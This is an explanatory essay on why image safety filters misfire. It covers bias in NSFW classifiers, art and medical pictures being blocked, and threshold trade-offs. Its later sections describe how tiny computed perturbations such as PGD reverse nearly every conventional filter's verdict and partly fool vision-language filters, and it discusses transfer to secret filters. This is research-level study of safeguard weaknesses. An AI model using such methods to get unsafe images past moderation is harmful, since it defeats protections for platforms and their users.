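- For the Stable Diffusion filter, faces mattered less. The influential regions were often food, including sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. When someone was eating, the food mattered more than the mouth.

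Neither of the other filters flagged any of the food-only pictures. Leu and colleagues suspect that these foods resemble some of the banned concepts in shape. That would explain why the LAION classifier, which learned from example pictures instead of measuring closeness to words, doesn't have this problem. Training seems to have made it rely on a different surface feature instead.

These are the clearest signs that the filters use irrelevant cues, since nudity rules ban neither women's faces nor doughnuts. But a heatmap only shows which part of the image influenced the filter, and the filter could be using any property of that part. A highlighted face might matter because it looks feminine, has make-up on, is skin-coloured, or fills the frame.

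Heatmaps also don't show when a score depends on a combination of regions. Suppose another filter gives 0.9 only when a face and bare shoulders are both visible, and 0.2 otherwise. If RISE hides each region independently in half of the copies, the pixels in both regions average 0.55 and the rest of the picture averages about 0.38. The heatmap highlights the face, even though a face alone could never get a picture flagged. The filter's actual rule, which requires bare skin as well as a face, is more reasonable than the highlighted face suggests.

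The choice of themes could also have been selective, because Leu and colleagues did not count how often each theme appeared in the wrongly flagged pictures or compare heatmaps of those pictures with heatmaps of pictures that passed. If faces were just as influential in the pictures that passed, faces would not explain why the others were flagged.

The audit included no banned pictures, so it can show that women's faces are correlated with false positives, but not whether explicit pictures without a woman's face get lower scores.

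### Changing one item of clothing

A better way to identify a cue is to change one thing in a picture and keep the rest the same. The journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann did this informally with a commercial filter in a Guardian investigation, which the Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reproduces in full. They ran hundreds of photographs through services that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other companies. Some rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is.

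Mauro posed for the clothing test himself. Microsoft's service gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when he held the bra beside him instead.

The bra covered some of his chest, so a filter that measured exposed skin should have given a lower score. Microsoft's service gave a much higher one, even when nobody was wearing the bra. This is strong evidence that the bra itself affected the score. But the test involved one man and one service, and it shows only that adding a bra can raise the score of a harmless picture.

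In the journalists' other comparisons, the photographs differed in more than one way. Microsoft's service gave 96% to a photograph of two women in underwear and 14% to one of two men in underwear, but the poses were also different. The service was also 90% confident that a picture of a pregnant belly was sexually suggestive, and Google's rated it very likely to be racy.

The medical pictures came from the US National Cancer Institute and showed how to perform a breast examination. Google gave one of them its highest raciness score, Microsoft labelled it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon labelled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label is arguably accurate, since the picture does show a bare breast, and the company said its service only reports what it detects and leaves the decision to human moderators. Microsoft's label is wrong because the picture is meant to teach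 a medical examination.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, disputed the suggestion of bias, saying that initial results did not indicate that these false positives were disproportionately common for women. Unlike Leu and colleagues, the journalists did not measure error rates on a random sample, so their examples can't settle the question.

The training labels could also explain the results, without any shortcut. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told the journalists that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures and might consider a woman exercising racy but a man exercising merely fit. Nobody outside Microsoft has seen the labels, but if she is right, the filter may have correctly learned faulty labels. Collecting more varied pictures would not fix that unless different people also labelled them. The result for the bra held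 beside Mauro fits this explanation less well, since few people would find that picture racier than one of him wearing the bra.

Swimwear also raises the scores of learned classifiers. Birhane and Prabhu's *Large image datasets* (2020) used one to search ImageNet for problematic pictures, and the bikini category had an average NSFW score of 0.859. That score is the sum of the porn, hentai and "sexy" scores, so it doesn't mean the classifier mistook the bikinis for pornography. Birhane and Prabhu also confirmed that 24 of the pictures in the category were voyeuristic photographs taken on beaches.

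### Whether newer filters show the same pattern

The three filters that Leu and colleagues audited all date from 2022 or earlier, and many developers now use vision-language models instead. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) reused the labelled pictures from Conceptual Captions to compare filters that measure embedding similarity against vision-language models that give a decision and a written reason. The gender gap varied in direction, with two models stricter on pictures of men and two removing more pictures of women. Models that gave reasons were not consistently less biased.

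Bias against pictures of women therefore depends on the model, as the contrast between the LAION classifier and the Stable Diffusion filter had already suggested. With the newer results, the first premise has less support than it had from the 2024 audit alone. A filter that is stricter with men might be using a different irrelevant cue, or it might be responding correctly to differences between the pictures, such as more bare chests in those of men. Error rates by gender can't show which explanation is right without a controlled change like the one in Mauro's test.

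Tests on other pictures support the older pattern, however. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and also found a gender bias. Old classifiers are still in use. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector from 2018 to measure how often image generators sexualise women. If that detector also responds to women's faces, it would overstate the difference between women and men.

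## Why art and medical pictures are blocked

A filter that flags doughnuts is using an irrelevant cue. Nude paintings and photographs of breast examinations are harder to interpret because they do show nudity, so a filter could block them without using an irrelevant cue. The filter's owner may have set a low threshold, the rule or the training labels may make no exception for art or medicine, or the picture may not show its purpose. If these explanations cover most blocked art and medical pictures, such pictures do little to support the second premise, that filters flag harmless pictures because of their surface features.

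### How much art three classifiers flagged

The most detailed measurements for art come from Riccio and colleagues. They tested NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a version of Yahoo's classifier) and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble trained on its own data. They ran all three on the same collections:

- 143 contemporary works showing nudity that online platforms, mostly Instagram and Facebook, had censored between 2016 and 2023. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals, supplied them. They come from almost 80 artists, and 67% are photographs or photorealistic drawings.
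- 3,173 works from the online collection WikiArt with the tag "male nude" or "female nude". Works showing women outnumber those showing men by four to one.
- 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit, recent enough that the classifiers had probably not trained on them.

Riccio and colleagues treated all the art as safe, so every flagged artwork counted as a false positive. The table gives the percentage of each collection that the classifiers flagged.

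| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

The collection of censored art includes only works that a platform had already objected to, so its rates don't show how often filters flag contemporary nudes in general. Because the collection has only 143 works, chance could also move each rate by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. The WikiArt rates may be too low, because developers could have trained the classifiers on some of the better-known paintings.

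Even so, each classifier passed more than half of the works that platforms had censored. Riccio and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved over the years, or that platforms may use stricter ones or have their own policies on artistic nudity.

### What the flagged nudes have in common

All three classifiers flagged the same 81 of the 3,173 WikiArt works. If they made their mistakes at random, all three would flag only about 7 of the same works (their individual rates multiplied by the number of works, or 0.080 × 0.358 × 0.074 × 3,173).

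Shared training could explain some of this agreement, since NudeNet was first trained on pictures that Yahoo's classifier seems to have labelled. But even if OpenNSFW2 had flagged every work that NudeNet flagged, chance agreement with Private Detector would produce only about 19 works flagged by all three. The false positives on WikiArt therefore have a pattern, as the second premise requires.

The result is different for the censored art, where all three classifiers flagged 5 works in common, about as many as expected by chance. The platforms' decisions had already narrowed this collection, which may have left the classifiers less to agree on.

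Riccio and colleagues compared those 5 works with the 55 censored works that all three classifiers passed. The flagged works were no more explicit, but they tended to show the body near the centre of the picture, with fewer objects and artistic elements around it. That would be a surface feature, since a plain background doesn't make a nude pornographic. This is the study's most direct evidence that surface features affect how classifiers treat art, but the researchers judged the difference by eye, and 5 works are too few to establish it.

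An artist's style also seems to matter. Zinaida Serebriakova made 53 of the WikiArt works, and 11 of them are among the 81 that all three classifiers flagged, though an even spread would give her only one or two. Amedeo Modigliani, with 54 works in the collection, has 3. Both are known for their female nudes, so the subjects' gender is unlikely to explain the difference. Serebriakova's figures are lifelike, while Modigliani's are elongated and simplified, and a classifier trained on photographs may respond more strongly to lifelike figures.

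This explanation also fits OpenNSFW2's results by period. The table gives the percentage of WikiArt nudes that each classifier flagged, with women before the slash and men after it.

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3 / 8.0 | 50.8 / 42.0 | 9.7 / 7.3 |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4 / 9.8 | 45.5 / 55.7 | 6.2 / 3.3 |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8 / 8.4 | 38.9 / 44.3 | 9.7 / 6.1 |
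| 1900–1950 | 7.8 / 3.5 | 36.9 / 34.0 | 8.1 / 2.5 |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9 / 4.2 | 29.8 / 31.0 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9 / 1.0 | 20.6 / 17.9 | 5.6 / 2.1 |

OpenNSFW2 flagged about half of the female nudes from before 1800 but only a fifth of those made since 2000. Earlier painters usually tried to make bodies look lifelike, and many later artists did not. The pattern is weaker for the other two classifiers. The 81 works that all three flagged are spread over the periods in roughly the same proportions as the whole collection.

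Even if lifelike nudes score higher, that would only partly support the second premise. A lifelike painting shows nudity more clearly than an abstract one, so a good nudity detector would score it higher even if it didn't distinguish art from other pictures. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need pictures that are equally explicit but differ in style.

The gender gap is much smaller here than the one Leu and colleagues found with LAION's classifier. Across the whole WikiArt collection, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the works showing women and 5.5% of those showing men. Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, and OpenNSFW2 flagged both at almost the same rate. The gap may be smaller because all the people in these works are nude, so differences in clothing can't widen it. But the two studies also used different classifiers and different pictures.

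### How much the threshold explains

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 27.8% of the pornography, compared with about 5% for the other two. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at recognising art. If so, the strictness that helps the other filters catch more pornography also makes them block some art.

The difference between the other two classifiers, however, must come from how they score pictures, not from their thresholds. NudeNet caught slightly more pornography than OpenNSFW2 and flagged less than a quarter as many WikiArt nudes. Changing OpenNSFW2's threshold to flag fewer nudes would also make it miss more pornography, so it can't match NudeNet on both counts at any threshold.

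Changing the threshold wouldn't fix all of Private Detector's mistakes either. It flagged about 31 of the censored artworks and passed about 850 of the pornographic pictures. If it used the same threshold for all of them, every one of those artworks scored higher than every one of those pornographic pictures. Nobody had altered the pornography to get it past the filter, so the filter can score art above pornography even when the pictures are ordinary.

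A stronger test would compare an old and a new filter on the same uploads. OpenAI did this with the classifier it released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

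Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which 400 are abusive. The new classifier flags 520 images and still finds about 400 abusive ones. Wrong flags fall from 600 to 120, and precision rises from 40% to 77%. The 400 is an assumption, but wrong flags would fall by about 480 whatever the figure. If OpenAI's estimate is right, at least 48% of the existing tool's flags were therefore wrong.

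OpenAI could have achieved the same result by raising the old tool's threshold only if almost all the abusive images scored higher than the 480 harmless ones that the new classifier no longer flags. In that case, the old threshold was needlessly low. More likely, the old tool scored some harmless images as high as abusive ones, and the new classifier separates them better. If so, the over-blocking came partly from the scores and not just from a cautious threshold.

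That doesn't show that surface features are the cause, because a count of flags doesn't show which harmless images the old tool flagged or what they had in common. The new classifier may do better because it ignores some irrelevant cues, or because it recognises more of what makes an image abusive.

The threshold still affects how many of the new classifier's flags are wrong. At fal, one of the companies that tested it, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags with high confidence scores. A company that also acted on lower scores would probably have a larger share of wrong flags. Developers in this field have rarely published the figures that would help others choose a threshold. OpenAI published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, which gives details of its classifier's trade-off between precision and the share of abusive images found. Rodriguez, Matias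 and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card as the first of its kind and said such information helps organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

### Rules and labels without exceptions

Some blocked art does break the platform's rules. In 2020, Facebook's rule, which also applied on Instagram, banned images of "real nude adults". An artist's photograph of a nude model fits that description even if it hangs in a gallery. Two-thirds of the works in the censored collection are photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the platforms may have followed their rules in removing many of them. Riccio and colleagues treated all artistic nudity as safe, which is a reasonable standard for judging classifiers but not the one the platforms used.

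A rule can also be deliberately broad because pictures leave out important facts. Fstoppers' *Understanding Instagram's Oversight Board Decision to Allow Nipples* explains that Meta wanted to stop people from sharing nude pictures of underage girls and pictures shared without the consent of the person shown. Moderators can't tell from a bare breast whether the woman is 17 or 18, so Meta banned bare female breasts in general. A classifier that followed this rule perfectly would still block many harmless pictures, because the rule uses a visible feature in place of age and consent.

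Fstoppers also mentions a study which found that 22% of the pictures of women's bodies that Instagram removed were false positives. The other 78% would then have broken Instagram's rules, even if some people might find the pictures reasonable.

In other cases, the classifier fails to apply an exception in the written rule. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture to raise awareness of breast cancer, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A classifier removed the post automatically, although Facebook's rule specifically allowed nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*. Facebook restored the post only after the Board had taken up the case, in December, when the October awareness campaign was already over.

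The classifier was trained to identify nudity in photographs, and it correctly identified nudity in this picture. The mistake was using that result as if the rule banned all nudity. The case therefore supports the explanation about missing exceptions, and there is no need to assume that an irrelevant cue such as a woman's face raised the score.

If missing exceptions were the only problem, teaching a classifier that artistic nudes are safe should solve it. Riccio and colleagues tried this by further training the three classifiers on most of the WikiArt nudes, labelled "safe", and most of the Reddit pictures, labelled "unsafe". They then tested the classifiers on 145 other pictures from each collection and on all 143 works of censored art.

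The new labels worked well for pictures like those in the training set. All three classifiers now gave the right answer for more than 95% of the held-out WikiArt nudes and more than 95% of the held-out pornography. But the censored art showed little or no improvement:

| Classifier | Censored art passed before (%) | Censored art passed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
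| Private Detector | 78.5 | 57.9 |

Further training made Private Detector pass more WikiArt nudes but flag almost twice as much of the censored art as before. A stricter threshold can't explain both changes, because it would have increased the flags in both collections.

The classifier may have learned to recognize paintings rather than artistic nudity, which would explain these results. The safe nudes in the training set came from an art collection made up largely of paintings, while the unsafe pictures were pornography from Reddit. The classifier could therefore separate the two groups by checking whether a picture looked like a painting. That rule would pass most of WikiArt and flag many nude photographs, including those by artists. If so, the new labels led the classifier to rely on a different surface feature.

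Riccio and colleagues conclude instead that the visual information might not be enough to distinguish these works from pornography. Their experiment can't rule this out, but their results may have a simpler explanation. They retrained only the last layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, so those networks could reweight their existing features but couldn't learn new ones. They also left the comparison between photographs and paintings to future work. If the retrained classifiers flagged the photographs in the censored collection much more often than the drawings, that would support the shortcut explanation.

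### When the picture does not show its purpose

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track an infection. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, and the boy's mother sent some to the doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had also backed up the photographs to Google, whose classifier for child abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) calls him Mark and describes a very similar case in Houston, where a father named Cassio had taken photographs at a paediatrician's request.

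The police investigated both fathers and cleared them, but Google stood by its decisions and did not restore either account. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. It said they had later found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they also considered problematic. Mark did not remember the video but thought it sounded like an ordinary family moment.

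Neither a low threshold nor a lack of exceptions in the training labels fully explains why Google flagged Mark's photographs. Google had trained its classifier on harmless pictures as well as potentially illegal ones so that it wouldn't flag babies in the bath. Google said its human reviewers had also looked at Mark's photographs, and the reporter who saw the photographs called the decision to flag them understandable. If people reach the same verdict as the classifier, its mistake probably doesn't come from a cue that only a machine would use.

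The evidence that cleared the fathers came from outside the pictures. The San Francisco police had Mark's messages, searches and location history, and Cassio showed a detective his communications with the paediatrician. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told The New York Times that it is hard to account for things "invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it.

A filter that works on the image alone gives two identical pictures the same score, even if one is for a doctor and the other is not. It has to treat both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

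The best that such a filter can do is estimate p, the share of pictures with this appearance that are banned. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a wrong flag. Passing the picture has an average cost of pM, and flagging it has an average cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a company considers a miss 99 times as bad as a wrong flag, it should flag every picture of a given kind when more than 1% of that kind are banned. Up to 99% of those flags could then be wrong, even if the filter reads the pixels perfectly and uses no shortcut. Missing context and a cautious threshold reinforce each other, and the rarity of banned pictures makes the problem worse, as in the earlier example of a million uploads.

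Some filters also measure things that can't separate harmless pictures from abusive ones. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that avoid training on abuse images by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. A photograph of a baby in the bath can trigger both, even if both are accurate. Companies that buy filters usually can't find out whether they work this way or were trained on confirmed abuse images, so it's hard to know why a particular family photograph was wrongly flagged.

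But missing context is a weaker explanation when the image itself shows its purpose. The image in the Brazilian breast cancer post included a Portuguese title explaining what the post was for and a description of the symptom below each photograph. According to the Oversight Board, the automated system failed to recognise the words "breast cancer".

In July 2021, Meta improved how Instagram detects text about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that Instagram would previously have removed. The figure doesn't show how many of these posts the reviewers allowed, or how many similar posts the system still removed. But it shows that a platform can treat some medical pictures differently by considering more of their content, while keeping its rule on nudity.

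Art often contains such clues too, like brushstrokes or an unusual composition. Riccio and colleagues used CLIP to build a classifier that compares each picture with phrases for art and pornography. It passed more of the censored art than any of the three NSFW classifiers and caught more pornography than Private Detector. It had no captions or artists' names, so the pictures must have contained useful information that the other classifiers missed or gave too little weight.

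Nobody appears to have measured how often nudity filters flag clinical photographs. PubMed, the main index of medical research, does not seem to list any study of it. Such a study would also have to separate the label from what a platform does with it. *Special Challenges of Sensitive Images*, a white paper on hospital picture archives, gives the example of an emergency photograph of a genital wound, tagged for nudity and gruesome content. These tags are accurate and can help a hospital protect patients' privacy, but on a social network the nudity tag could lead to the picture's removal.

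The known medical cases therefore give little support to the second premise. The breast cancer post, the fathers' photographs and at least some of the breast examination pictures in the Guardian's test showed real nudity, and a filter could have flagged them for that reason alone. A researcher could test whether surface features also matter by comparing clinical photographs that show the same amount of nudity but differ in framing, lighting or whether a face is visible. If the flag rates differed, nudity and missing context could not be the only causes.

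## Why changes too small to see can reverse the verdict

The shared-cause claim covers misses as well as false positives. Its third premise is that banned pictures can lose the surface features a filter relies on and still keep their content. A perturbation too small to see clearly leaves the content unchanged, because the picture looks just as explicit as before. It is harder to show that the picture has lost a surface feature, since nobody can see what changed.

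### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple classifier can have this weakness if its input contains enough numbers. Imagine a filter that multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If each number can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation moves every number in whichever direction lowers the sum. None of the small effects cancel out, and the sum falls by

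ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001 and each number changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture file. Each change moves the sum by only about 0.00001, but together they move it by about 1.5.

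If the signs are random instead, about half the changes raise the sum and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, the total change is typically about 0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528, or 0.004. The aligned perturbation moves the sum nearly 400 times as far, even though both alter every number by the same amount.

Classifiers often turn such a sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A picture with a sum of 1.5 scores 0.82, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 flags it. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to 0.50 and the picture passes, while the random one leaves the score at 0.82. The aligned perturbation would lower a score of 0.99 only to 0.96, so this filter would still flag the pictures it scores highest, though a filter with larger weights could miss those too.

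Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each picture contained only 784 numbers, so each number had to change by more (0.25), but people could still read the digits.

They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. The networks it examined consist of many linear pieces joined at bends, with more bends in the direction of a computed perturbation than in a random direction. The sum above is therefore an incomplete model of a deep network, but it still helps explain the weakness, because small effects can add up across the bends as long as most of them push the score the same way.

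### Why random noise doesn't reveal the problem

A fragile filter can look stable if a developer tests it by adding random noise to pictures and checking whether the verdicts change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) showed mathematically that a classifier with many inputs can withstand random noise even on pictures very close to its decision boundary, where the verdict changes.

In the simplest case, the boundary is flat, and the smallest perturbation that crosses it pushes the picture straight towards it. In a picture of 150,528 numbers, typically only about 1/388 of a random perturbation's length lies in that direction. Even random noise ten times as large as the smallest successful perturbation would therefore cover less than 3% of the distance.

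*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares computed and random perturbations of ImageNet photographs. Small computed perturbations changed a ResNet-50's answer on 94.2% of the photographs. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as large, on each of those photographs, and only 2.5% were misclassified even once.

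The gap was smaller for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, which contain 3,072 numbers each. There, random noise of the same relative size fooled the classifiers at least once on about 41% of the vulnerable pictures. The classifiers and tasks also differed, but the result fits the theory's prediction that random noise is less likely to expose the weakness in larger pictures.

Training with random noise also does little to remove the weakness. When Goodfellow and colleagues added noise to a digit classifier's training pictures, computed perturbations still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test pictures, compared with 89% without the noise.

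### A test of seven filters

Qu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on image safety filters. Their UnsafeBench collection contains 10,146 pictures, about half from the web and half made by image generators, and 4,048 of them are unsafe. They searched for candidates with 158 phrases covering 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, including sexual content, violence and hate.

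The researchers tested seven filters whose internal workings are public. Five are conventional classifiers: NudeNet, Q16, the LAION classifier, the Stable Diffusion filter and MultiHeaded, another classifier built on CLIP. The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are vision-language models. For each filter, the researchers drew three samples of 500 pictures that it had classified correctly. They then altered the pictures, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01, and measured robust accuracy, the share that the filter still classified correctly.

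The perturbations were either random noise or computed with one of three standard methods for making adversarial examples (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD). The table gives the percentage robust accuracy on the web pictures and the average that Qu and colleagues published.

| Filter | Random noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
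| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 41.7 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| LAION classifier | 99.9 | 60.3 | 42.3 | 0.1 | 50.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 50.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 16.3 | 47.2 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 45.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Random noise almost never changed the verdicts of the five conventional filters, while PGD reversed nearly all of them. PGD also worked on generated pictures, where the filters' robust accuracy was at most 0.3%.

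The published averages make the filters look more robust than they are because they include the random noise. NudeNet averages 29.9% overall, but only 6.6% over the three computed perturbations. Even 6.6% is too high if the question is whether any small change can reverse the verdict. The lowest score in each row is a better guide, because only one method has to succeed.

The samples included both safe and unsafe pictures, and robust accuracy doesn't separate the two. This hardly matters for the conventional filters under PGD, because they kept their verdict on at most one or two of every 500 pictures. Practically all the unsafe pictures got through, and practically all the safe ones were flagged. For the vision-language models, the scores don't show how many of the reversals were unsafe pictures getting through.

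Most filters were less robust on generated pictures than on web pictures. MultiHeaded's average dropped the most, from 50.7% to 40.8%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the filters were less confident about generated pictures, so a smaller change was enough to reverse the verdict. In the linear example, likewise, a picture that scores 0.82 is easier to push below the threshold than one that scores 0.99.

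### How easy is "easy"?

These results show that almost every picture has a tiny change that reverses a conventional filter's verdict, but not that an ordinary user could find it. The three methods rely on gradients, which describe how the filter's output responds to each number in the picture. Computing gradients requires access to the filter's internals, whereas someone who uploads a picture to a social network usually learns only whether the platform removed it. Qu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of this test because OpenAI doesn't provide its gradients.

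However, keeping a filter secret only partly protects it, because perturbations computed for one network often work on others, even those with a different design and different training pictures. Many filters also share a public component, CLIP. But UnsafeBench did not measure how often a perturbation made for one filter fools another, so it can't show how easy a secret filter would be to bypass.

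### Are vision-language models more robust?

Under PGD, 71.2% of LLaVA's verdicts stayed the same, compared with at most 0.2% for any conventional filter on the same kind of picture. LLaVA might be more robust, or PGD might have been a weaker test for it.

The DeepFool results suggest that the test was at least partly the cause. PGD did more damage than DeepFool to every conventional filter, but less to both vision-language models. If both methods were run on the same pictures, at least 25% of them withstood PGD but not DeepFool, so PGD missed changes within the limit that would have reversed the verdict.

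The task was also harder to set up for vision-language models. A conventional filter produces a score, which the perturbation only has to raise or lower. A vision-language model writes an answer, so the perturbation had to steer the text towards "safe" or "unsafe", and it could disturb the model without producing the required answer.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. This has happened often. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists many defences that looked effective until other researchers broke them.

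LLaVA and four of the five conventional filters all use CLIP to process pictures, so CLIP alone can't explain LLaVA's higher scores. The language model may add some real robustness. The safest reading is that a change of 0.01 or less can reverse at least 54% of LLaVA's correct verdicts on web pictures and at least 84% of InstructBLIP's. Both models still do better than the conventional filters, but nobody knows by how much.

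### Patterns that people can't see

The third premise also requires the altered pictures to have lost a surface feature. The best evidence for this is the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In it, a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from the faint patterns that perturbations had added.

They also ran a harder version, in which the wrong labels followed a fixed rule instead of being random. For example, every altered picture of a dog might be labeled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs. The table shows the percentage of unaltered test photographs that the networks classified correctly. The second collection is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

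| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The faint patterns were enough for a network to reach 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the visible features contradicted them. A network can therefore learn faint patterns even when more obvious features are available.

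In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made training pictures that contained mainly the features used by an already robust network, which removed many of the faint patterns. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way became more robust.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated this on CIFAR-10. Training on the cleaned pictures instead of ordinary ones raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% for perturbations of up to 3/255 (about 0.012, close to UnsafeBench's limit), and from 0.7% to 2.0% for perturbations of up to 8/255. The faint patterns therefore seem to cause much of the weakness to very small changes, but removing them this way gives little protection against slightly larger ones. The paper also found that the network trained on cleaned pictures still used some fragile patterns.

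The same work estimated how many adversarial examples don't depend on such patterns. The researchers trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and tested them on each picture before and after the perturbation. If the copies' answers also shifted, the perturbation had probably changed a pattern that all the networks had learned from the data. If their answers barely changed, the example was probably an adversarial bug, specific to the original network.

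They measured the shift on a scale where 0 means the copies' answers didn't change and 1 means the answers changed as much as they do between two ordinary pictures, one from each category. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples whose shift fell below each of two cut-offs.

| Largest change allowed | Shift below 0.01 | Shift below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1 | 64.3 |
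| 3/255 | 14.3 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

At 3/255, bugs made up 14% to 40% of the successful examples, depending on the cut-off. If safety filters behaved like this network, shared patterns would explain most of the reversals in UnsafeBench, but a substantial minority would be unrelated to surface features. This estimate is rough at best, because the network classified tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, while the filters take much larger pictures, in which more small changes can add up.

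Bugs were also fragile. The researchers made a set of adversarial examples designed not to fool the other copies, then applied ordinary random changes such as flipping, cropping and slight rotation. These changes restored the correct label for about 86% of the pictures, compared with 4.5% of standard adversarial examples.

### Explanations that need no shortcut

Some researchers think the weakness comes from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. If they are right, a filter could use all the right features and still be easy to fool.

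Shafahi and colleagues start with points on a sphere. Suppose a classifier assigns half of a globe to one category and the other half to another. If the globe is the Earth and the boundary is the equator, the northern hemisphere plus a strip about 640 kilometres wide to its south (a tenth of the Earth's radius) covers 55% of the surface. Most of the southern hemisphere is still far from the boundary. In n dimensions, a half plus a strip of relative width ε covers at least

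1 − √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. With 1,000 dimensions and the same relative width of 0.1, that is 99.6%. Almost every point in one category is then a short step from the other, and moving the boundary doesn't help, because dividing the sphere into any other two equal shapes leaves at least as many points near the boundary.

However, pictures aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the guarantee weakens when the pictures in a category are packed into a small part of the space. They conclude that the main cause is how the pictures are distributed rather than the number of dimensions. An accurate classifier also doesn't have to have this weakness, since perturbations that reverse a network's verdict generally don't fool people. Training on the cleaned pictures made networks more robust without reducing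 the number of pixels, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer geometric account, based on the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a concept. To find examples for CLIP, they adjusted random noise until CLIP rated it a very close match to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom". The resulting images still looked like noise to people. These images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A description made of meaningless letters gave much the same result.

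The researchers argue that a set this large comes close to every possible picture, so a small change is enough to move any picture into it. Among the 18 networks they compared on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, as they had predicted. But even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions, while natural pictures had about 10.

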